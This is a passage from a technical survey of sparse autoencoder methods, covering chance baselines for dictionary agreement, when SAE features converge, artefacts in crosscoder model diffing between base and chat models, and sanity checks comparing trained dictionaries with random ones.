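In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln n). The best match for a given latent among n random ones is therefore about

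√(2 ln n / d)

For n = 4,096 and d = 512, ln n is 8.32, so the null is √(16.64 / 512), or about 0.18. This formula gives slightly high values at realistic sizes, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.16. Liu derived a version that came within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

| Latents | Dimensions | Approximate null |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128 | 0.36 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.18 |
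| 4,096 | 2,304 | 0.08 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 0.42 |
| 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.10 |

An MMCS of 0.35 is therefore about what chance would produce for 4,096 latents in 128 dimensions, but about four times the chance level in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The chance level also rises with dictionary size, so enlarging two dictionaries can raise their MMCS even if neither has learned anything.

Dividing by the null helps, but the ratios can't be compared across networks. Liu's final score of 0.73 on the arithmetic network is 2.44 times a null of about 0.30, and even a perfect score there would be only 3.3 times the null. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, the null is probably between 0.10 and 0.12, so a ratio of 4.5 means an MMCS of only about 0.5. Agreement is therefore probably lower on Pythia-410M despite the higher ratio. A fairer scale is the share of the distance from the null to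 1 that the score covers, which is about 61% for the arithmetic network and perhaps 45% for Pythia-410M.

The average can also hide a group of well-matched latents. An early forum post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, compared dictionaries for a network with 128-dimensional activations. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) fell as the dictionaries grew, even though the number of close matches rose, because the number of unmatched latents rose faster. A histogram of the individual similarities shows both groups, with the unmatched latents between 0.25 and 0.4, as expected for random directions.

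Latents in real dictionaries often cluster, unlike independent random directions. To allow for this, Lim and colleagues built their null by rotating one whole dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No latent in the rotated comparisons reached a similarity of 0.7, so clustering alone does not explain the matches they found.

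### A false peak after resampling

Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning the right features. When Liu reset dead latents during training on the arithmetic network, MMCS between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, well above the 0.73 that ordinary TopK training reached after more than 1,000 epochs. It then fell below the level of runs without resets. A researcher who checked agreement only at epoch 10 would have concluded that the resets had made the dictionaries highly reproducible.

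Liu attributes the peak to the training dynamics. One possible mechanism is that resampling resets dead latents to match badly reconstructed inputs, as in Bricken and colleagues' version. Arithmetic on two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so two runs may well reset their latents to many of the same ones. The latents would then match because resampling had copied the same inputs into both dictionaries, and they would become less similar as training continued. Comparing the reset latents across runs separately from the others would test this.

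Comparing against the random null doesn't catch this problem, because 0.888 is far above it. The only safeguard is to measure agreement several times and leave a long interval after the last reset.

### Why the directions lag behind

Features settle later than reconstruction partly because rare latents get few updates, like the rare features in the toy network described earlier. In a run of 5 million tokens, a latent active on 1% of tokens has 50,000 inputs to learn from, while one active on 1 token in 100,000 has only 50. With 500 million tokens, the rare latent would have 5,000.

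*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analysed this slowdown and introduced BeFOND, a method designed to correct it. BeFOND has no encoder and rescales updates to the dictionary so that, in theory, it learns rare and common features at the same rate. On synthetic data it recovered the known features more accurately than ordinary SAEs and needed substantially fewer samples.

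On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched the sparse probing scores of public SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on 8 billion. These scores are weaker evidence that BeFOND's latents had settled, because in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SAEs also came close to their final probing scores after 5 million tokens, when few of their latents had reached their final directions.

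Benchmark scores can settle early partly because a good score doesn't require precise decoder directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that restricted SAEs, including some whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting values, did about as well as fully trained ones on several benchmarks.

### When more data must give the same features

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when two SAEs, one trained on all of a dataset and one on a random fraction of it, must end up with the same directions. As the dataset grows, the difference between them shrinks to zero if four conditions hold:

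1. Both runs have the same objective, including the same design, sparsity setting and mix of data.
2. With enough data, the average loss on the training sample approaches the average over all possible data, for every dictionary at once.
3. Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same directions, apart from the order of the latents, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

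To prove this, let a be the largest gap between the sample loss and the loss over all data, and let η be the gap between the trained SAE's sample loss and the lowest sample loss. The trained SAE's loss over all data is then at most 2a + η above the minimum. One a covers the error in estimating the trained SAE's loss from a sample, and the other covers the same error for the best dictionary. Suppose every dictionary that differs from the best one by more than ε has a loss at least Δ above the minimum. Once 2a + η falls below Δ, the trained SAE must be within ε of the best dictionary. The same argument applies to the other SAE, so the two are close to each other.

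If dictionaries with quite different directions have nearly equal losses, Δ is tiny, so the loss will look flat long before it is close enough to the minimum to determine the directions. In the Gemma example, fewer than a third of the latents at 50 million tokens matched the reference, even though training on 450 million more tokens raised loss recovered by only 0.002.

A researcher can satisfy the condition on objectives by choosing data at random. Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activation vectors that were as far apart as possible, which breaks this condition. At the smallest budget on Gemma, the selected vectors were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. This selection gave higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. A better interpretability score could therefore come from changing the data the dictionary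 describes.

The condition on sample losses is reasonable for large datasets, although rare features may require a great deal of data. The condition on training is much harder to meet because SAE training has many local minima. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives sample sizes that guarantee a unique dictionary, but leaves open the conditions under which the usual training methods will find it.

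The requirement for a single best dictionary also fails in some known cases. In the earlier example of features that lie in one plane, no amount of data will favour one set of latents. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues more generally that the objective itself, averaged over all possible data, can favour merged features, split features and alternatives that depend on the seed.

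Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the SAEs will agree, possibly on a dictionary with absorbed features. It also gives no convergence rate, so researchers can't use it to determine how many tokens are enough.

### What to plot before stopping

The most useful curve is the share of latents with a strict match in a run from another seed, plotted against the number of training tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) plots a similar curve, with MMCS instead, for pairs of TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It compares the standard design with one that fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. The modified SAEs agreed more throughout training, which a single measurement at the end would not have shown.

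A researcher deciding whether to stop should plot:

- **Strict matches between seeds**, with the result for a rotated dictionary on the same axes. The token axis should be logarithmic, so that equal distances mean equal multiples of training.
- **The same share for rare and common latents separately.** The overall curve can flatten while rare latents are still improving.
- **The correlation between matched latents' activations on new text**, since agreement in behaviour can lag behind agreement in direction.
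- **Loss, L0 and the number of dead latents**, with marks wherever the researcher reset latents or changed the learning rate.

At least three seeds are preferable, but the pairwise scores are not independent. Five seeds give ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run can shift four of the ten scores. Because of the learning-rate schedule, the final comparison should also use completed runs of different lengths.

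If training a second SAE takes too much compute, a single run gives some indication of which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics, including how close a latent's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. At 1 billion tokens, the predictor ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. A predictor fitted at 50 million tokens did so only 70% of the time at 1 billion, so it is poor at forecasting the effects of longer training.

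A flat curve of strict matches is a good reason to stop training only if it has already risen well above the null. A curve that is flat near zero could be the start of an S-shaped rise, as with Lim and colleagues' SAEs at k = 64, or a sign of a bad setting, as at k = 256. A large L0 relative to the number of dimensions, or a large share of dead latents, suggests a bad setting, which the researcher should change before starting a longer run.

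## Features that appeared to exist only in the chat model

More training does not help when the loss favours a wrong dictionary. The original form of the crosscoder, an SAE variant for comparing two networks, had this problem. It made it look as if fine-tuning had added thousands of concepts to a chat model, although most were already in the base model.

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, which is one kind of fine-tuning. Worrying behaviours, such as flattery, can emerge at this stage, so a list of what changed inside the network would help safety researchers. They call comparing the two models to find these changes "model diffing".

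### One dictionary for two networks

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. A crosscoder takes the activations of both networks on the same text and computes one activation f for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, which reconstruct the two networks separately:

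x̂_base = Σ f d_base + a constant vector

x̂_chat = Σ f d_chat + a constant vector

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The sums run over all latents. Because the L1 penalty includes the lengths of the directions, designers don't have to fix those lengths at 1, and the lengths can carry information. If a concept exists only in the chat model, d_base adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink it to zero.

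Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models, the latents fell into three clear groups: base only, chat only and shared. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 latents of its own, which they interpreted as features that fine-tuning had removed or added. They described the work as very preliminary and warned that most of these latents were not immediately interpretable.

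Their reading assumes that a zero-length base direction means the base model lacks the concept. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this assumption can be false.

### Complete shrinkage

The first fault, complete shrinkage, occurs when the L1 penalty removes a base direction that is weak but real. Suppose the base model represents a concept in the same direction as the chat model but at 0.3 of the strength. Let p be the amount of the concept that the latent adds to the chat reconstruction, and q the amount it adds to the base reconstruction. On an input that contains the concept, the loss is

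(1 − p)² + (0.3 − q)² + λ(p + q)

The best values are p = 1 − λ/2 and q = 0.3 − λ/2, or q = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, p is 0.6 and q is 0, so the latent appears to belong to the chat model alone. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would have a penalty of λ√(p² + q²), which shrinks both amounts in proportion. Here the amounts would be 0.62 and 0.19, and the base direction would still be 30% as long as the chat direction.

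### Latent decoupling

The second fault, latent decoupling, occurs when other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose both networks represent a concept identically, with strength 2 along a direction of length 1. Before multiplying by λ, one shared latent has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together have the same penalty, 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Both options also reconstruct the concept perfectly, so the loss is the same.

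The separate latents can even have an advantage if the networks use the concept in partly different contexts. A correct dictionary then needs three latents: one for inputs where both networks use the concept, and one per network for inputs where only that network uses it. The table compares this dictionary with one that has only the two separate latents, for a concept of strength 1.

| Where the concept is present | Penalty, three latents | Penalty, two latents | Active latents, three latents | Active latents, two latents |
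|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties are equal, but the two-latent dictionary has a spare latent that can reduce error elsewhere. Its "chat-only" latent is also active on inputs where the base model represents the concept.

Minder and colleagues expected BatchTopK to reduce both faults. It doesn't penalize the lengths, so it creates no pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which discourages the two-latent dictionary because that dictionary uses two latents where the correct one uses one.

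### Testing a latent against the base model

To find the false latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and asks how much of it is present in each network when the latent is active. For a set of target vectors y, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

where the sum now runs over inputs. This is a least-squares fit with one unknown. If d_chat has length 1, the solution is

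β = Σ f (y · d_chat) / Σ f²

The test fits β once for each network and takes the ratio

ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the direction is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

The two ratios use different targets, y, to distinguish the two faults. For the error ratio, y is the activations minus the contributions of all other latents. A high value indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model contains something that the latent should have reconstructed. For the reconstruction ratio, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value indicates decoupling, because other latents contribute the same direction to the base reconstruction. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

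In an example with invented numbers, a latent has activations of 2, 1 and 1 on three inputs, so Σ f² is 6. The table gives y · d_chat for each input.

| Target | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, error | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Base model, error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat model, reconstruction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Base model, reconstruction | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

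The error ratio is 0.5 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.1, so this latent fails the test because of complete shrinkage. If the base model's error values were all 0 and its reconstruction values were 2, 1 and 0, the error ratio would be 0 and the reconstruction ratio would be 0.83, which would indicate decoupling.

The test checks only the chat direction, so a concept that the base model represents in a different direction can still appear new. The test may therefore undercount false latents.

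### Most of the 3,176 latents were false

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents each on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty, the other used BatchTopK, and both had an L0 of about 100. They called a latent chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
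| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| False chat-only latents (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 | 1 |

Under L1, 67% of the chat-only latents were false even by this lenient standard. So at most about a third could have passed the stricter thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, while most of the BatchTopK latents passed them.

BatchTopK also found more real differences. It had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. The lengths alone picked out only 134 latents, so they missed some chat-specific ones, but they were a good guide to the ratios. Many of the 134 were easy to interpret, including latents for refusals, false statements by the user and personal questions to the model.

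The L1 crosscoder showed signs of decoupling. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. But these pairs can explain only a small part of the 2,132 false latents. The rest must involve shrinkage or concepts that several base latents reconstruct together.

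The same comparison on four other pairs of networks gave similar results.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

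The last two rows show no false positives from BatchTopK for the medical and reasoning models, but this is less reassuring than it looks because BatchTopK found no fine-tuned-only latents in either model.

### Do the latents affect behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test that doesn't rely on the ratios. They took the base model's activations and, for a chosen set of latents, replaced the base directions' contribution with the chat directions' contribution. They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

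The researchers used the 3,176 chat-only latents for L1 and used the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by length score for BatchTopK. They split each set in half by the same score.

| Latents replaced | KL divergence, L1 | KL divergence, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Half that looked more chat-specific | 0.241 | 0.230 |
| Half that looked less chat-specific | 0.242 | 0.267 |

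Sorting the latents by length identified the more important ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, sorting by length made no difference, and near the start of a response the half that looked less chat-specific did better (0.619 against 0.740). Sorting the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified the more important ones.

Replacing every latent in the dictionary closed about 59% of the gap for both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the two models as the other crosscoder had, but the lengths of its directions were a poor guide to which latents captured it.

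### The three peaks came from the loss

Minder and colleagues concluded that the clean separation into three groups in Lindsey and colleagues' comparison, which had looked like a discovery about fine-tuning, was an artefact of the loss. The histogram of relative lengths had a large peak for shared latents and a smaller one at each end. Minder and colleagues reproduced this shape with L1, but when they used BatchTopK with the same networks, layer and L0, the end peaks almost disappeared.

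Anthropic's follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, supports this. It reports that adding the two lengths separately encourages exclusive latents, and that a single length calculated over both networks does not produce them. It also reports nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two networks in each comparison. Synthetic data showed the same symmetry when both networks had the same features but often activated them at different times. That is close to decoupling, which adds one latent to each side for every concept it splits.

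Training the L1 crosscoder for longer would not have removed the false latents, because a shrunken direction has zero length at the minimum of the loss, and a decoupled pair has the same loss as the correct latent. The L1 crosscoder would also have passed the usual checks. It explained about 84% of the variance, compared with 88% for BatchTopK, and one could not tell from those figures that two-thirds of its chat-only latents were false.

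A second training run would probably have reproduced the fault. Minder and colleagues had something close to a second run in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. It used the same two networks and the same point between layers, but had only 16,384 latents and did not use Gemma's official chat format. About 18% of its 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents, the same as in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, and signs of shrinkage were even stronger. The fault therefore appeared again with a different team, dictionary size and text format, as expected if the L1 penalty causes it.

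Changing the sparsity method, or checking the latents against the base model's activations, revealed the problem. Lindsey and colleagues had also remarked that most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret, which was an early warning.

### What BatchTopK leaves out

BatchTopK crosscoders still favour shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network reduces the total error by 1.2, so the crosscoder selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the total by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active latents separately for each network, which removes this advantage. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase.

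In a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) questioned whether crosscoders should be the default tool. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the two networks' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error alone also closed 60%, so the error mattered as much to behaviour as the reconstruction did.

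*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves some latents for each network in advance, in order to compare unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In synthetic data, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. The design forces each reserved latent to have zero length in the other network, so a zero length is not evidence of exclusivity. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separately trained linear map to translate each latent's direction into the other network, and checked whether it had the same effect on that network's text.

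Training length can affect whether these real differences are found, though longer training cannot fix the L1 faults. In the synthetic tests, every design learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so a short run could miss the exclusive ones. The results on real models also varied between runs. A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, which differed in seed or in the number of reserved latents. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and latents for narrower pro-China narratives in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that their method can perform poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison behind the original crosscoder results.

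*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the kind of narrow fine-tuning where BatchTopK had found nothing. Such training changes activations only slightly and on few inputs, so almost all of the limited number of active latents go to features the two models share. Delta-Crosscoder reserves most of the dictionary's latents for differences between the models and adds a loss for reconstructing the change in activations from those latents alone.

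The new crosscoder was tested on 10 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word. In every model, strengthening or weakening some of its latents changed the behaviour, while no latents from earlier crosscoders had comparable effects. The explained variance of the new and standard versions typically differed by only one or two percentage points, so reconstruction scores would not have shown which version had captured the change.

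## Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

In several of these cases, a faulty dictionary scored well on standard benchmarks. Researchers can test how informative a good score is by running the same benchmark on a partly or wholly random dictionary. If the random dictionary scores nearly as well, the trained dictionary's score is weak evidence that training found the network's features.

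In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether an SAE's score depends on its training. They held part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest on an ordinary language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score depends on the language model's training, by fully training SAEs on models with random weights.

### Three designs failed on synthetic data and one did not

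Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each input combined about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000, to imitate the many rare features of real networks. A BatchTopK SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 297 of the 3,200 features (9%), and a JumpReLU SAE recovered 225 (7%). Nearly all of these were among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, which should have helped, each of the two designs recovered just 3 features while still explaining 67% of the variance.

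TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. An early abstract reported the 9% figure for SAEs in general, but the revised abstract limits the failure to three of the four designs. TopK's success shows that an SAE could recover these features, so something about the other designs or their training must have caused the failure. The cause wasn't a wrong L0 target, which had hurt results in other synthetic tests.

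Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on the data from *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Explained variance put the four designs in the same order, so it was useful for ranking them here, even though a high value did not mean that an SAE had found the features.

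One objection is that real activations may be easier than synthetic ones. The first synthetic dataset had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B typically used one latent for every 14. They answer a related objection, that their synthetic features were independent, by arguing that adding correlations would hardly help. They are probably right, because correlated features cause absorption and mixing, but their answer doesn't address the higher density of active features in the synthetic data.

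They also conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic data, because partly random versions of TopK did about as well as the trained version on real activations. This does not follow, because if the benchmarks can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, they can't be used to show that TopK's is poor.

### Freezing part of an SAE

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

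- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The SAE can still learn when to activate each latent and how strongly.
- A frozen encoder has random directions to look for. The SAE can still learn how strong a match must be to activate a latent, and what the latent then writes.
- A softly frozen decoder starts with random directions and can move them, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start. The encoder is free.

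Three tests then measured the quality of the latents. In the automated interpretability test, one language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. Another model uses the description to distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that don't. The score is the second model's accuracy, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

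Sparse probing predicted a concept, such as a person's profession, from either the one latent or the five that best indicate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaced some of the latent activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

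| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability and the softly frozen one about 0.87. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, though these included convincing latents for concepts such as sports team names.

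The headline result, that random baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and editing, uses the best baseline for each test. The softly frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), and the frozen decoder came close in one-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72), but no single baseline came close on all three.

### Why the baselines score well

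Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder restricts these scores only indirectly. Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the five-latent probing score at 0.86, although every latent now had the wrong decoder direction. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

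A large dictionary also raises the baselines' scores. Probing searches tens of thousands of latents for the best match to each concept, and some will match by chance. Scores on the editing test benefit in a similar way, because the test trains a filter that chooses which latents to replace.

The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would get 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better than no edit.

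On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs had editing scores of only 0.51 to 0.53. One of the Llama baselines had collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485. The editing test could therefore barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones on these layers.

Some of the close results may be noise. In Chanin's audit, two SAEs scored once each had to differ by about 0.035 in one-latent probing before the difference was reliable, and the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but three is still few. With five latents, the gap was 0.05 and Chanin's threshold was 0.012, so the apparent near match came from the less sensitive test.

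Korznikov and colleagues report 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, covering two designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Explained variance is close to what training directly optimises, so freezing half the SAE was likely to reduce it.

### How much can a softly frozen latent learn?

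The softly frozen decoder produced the most striking results, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a feature's direction lying within reach of any latent is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must score well by making tiny adjustments to random directions.

The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a cosine similarity of 1 between a latent and the feature. A similarity of 0.8 allows a latent to turn by 37°, which is not tiny. Suppose a latent starts at r, and a feature f is at right angles to it. The latent can move to

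0.8r + 0.6f

which has a similarity of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the feature, far above the chance level of about 0.1.

Several latents together can then reconstruct f better than one can. One latent pointing this way can remove 36% of the squared error caused by leaving out f. Five latents that were initialized differently can remove 74%, because their f components add up while their random components partly cancel.

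Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits, which help show how much the movement matters. The second column of the table gives the highest similarity a latent could reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to the feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
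| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The last row differs from the frozen decoder in the earlier table. Korznikov and colleagues drew that decoder's directions to match the covariance of the real activations. Matching the covariance alone raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, so even a frozen dictionary can contain some information about the network.

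Probing hardly depends on whether the decoder's directions can move during training, since the completely frozen decoder did slightly better than the softly frozen ones. Editing depends on it much more, as letting the directions turn by up to 18° (a limit of 0.95) raised the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69. The softly frozen SAE therefore learned a good deal about the network, so its success at editing is not evidence that random directions work as well as trained ones.

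The restricted SAE may be more useful as a model of an SAE that stopped training early. Korznikov and colleagues chose the similarity limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train normally. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, their similarity to their starting points was still around 0.8. If an SAE restricted to this range gets nearly full marks for interpretability and editing, those tests would probably also miss an ordinary run that ended far too soon.

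### Trained SAEs on random networks

Heap and colleagues used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens from each of several versions of a model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one version keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
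- a control with trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

Descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE were scored by fuzzing, in which a scoring model sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Explained variance was broadly similar too. Repeating some of the tests with 1 billion training tokens gave similar results, so short SAE training does not explain the findings.

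The control suggests that the high scores come from a consistent link between each token and its vector, which the random models kept. The control kept the trained weights but lost this link, and its descriptions scored poorly. In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent in layer 12 responded to the word "small", and another in layer 24 to "tasks". Such patterns are easy to describe and are real properties of the input, but the network did not learn them.

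A short calculation shows how such structure can survive in a random network. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, but their directions are now WD, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made even structureless noise easier to represent sparsely, which suggests that random networks create some apparent structure. The paper leaves open which effect matters more.

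An SAE that finds token latents in a random network may therefore be working correctly. The result undermines the use of high interpretability scores as evidence of what a network has learned, but it does not show that SAEs invent features. The paper's change of title reflects this. Heap and colleagues first published it as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The first abstract presented the result as a problem with SAEs, while the later version presents it more as a problem with average scores.

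They did find a measure that separated the two kinds of network. For each latent, they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a given token in its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "small" has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an H of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained model, H rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it generally stayed low.

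H alone is not enough to distinguish trained networks from random ones, because the noise control also had high values. The difference was clearest when Heap and colleagues plotted H against the interpretability score for each latent. In random networks, latents that responded to many different tokens usually had poor descriptions. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and had good descriptions.

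### What an average explanation score can hide

An average over latents can hide this kind of difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the latents in two dictionaries respond to single tokens and score 0.9. The other 10%, which a safety assessor would care about most, score 0.9 in one dictionary, where they represent abstract concepts, and 0.6 in the other, where they represent nothing clear. The averages are 0.90 and 0.87, the same as for Korznikov and colleagues' trained and softly frozen SAEs.

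That gap of 0.03 is also hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. When Chanin repeatedly scored the same SAE using 200 random latents, the number Korznikov and colleagues also used, the standard deviation was about 0.01. The gap is therefore only about twice the typical difference between two scorings of one SAE.

The scoring method can affect interpretability scores more than the dictionary does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in these scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), summarizing recent work on the scores, reports that such choices have more effect than the SAE's design and that fuzzing is the least stable scoring method.

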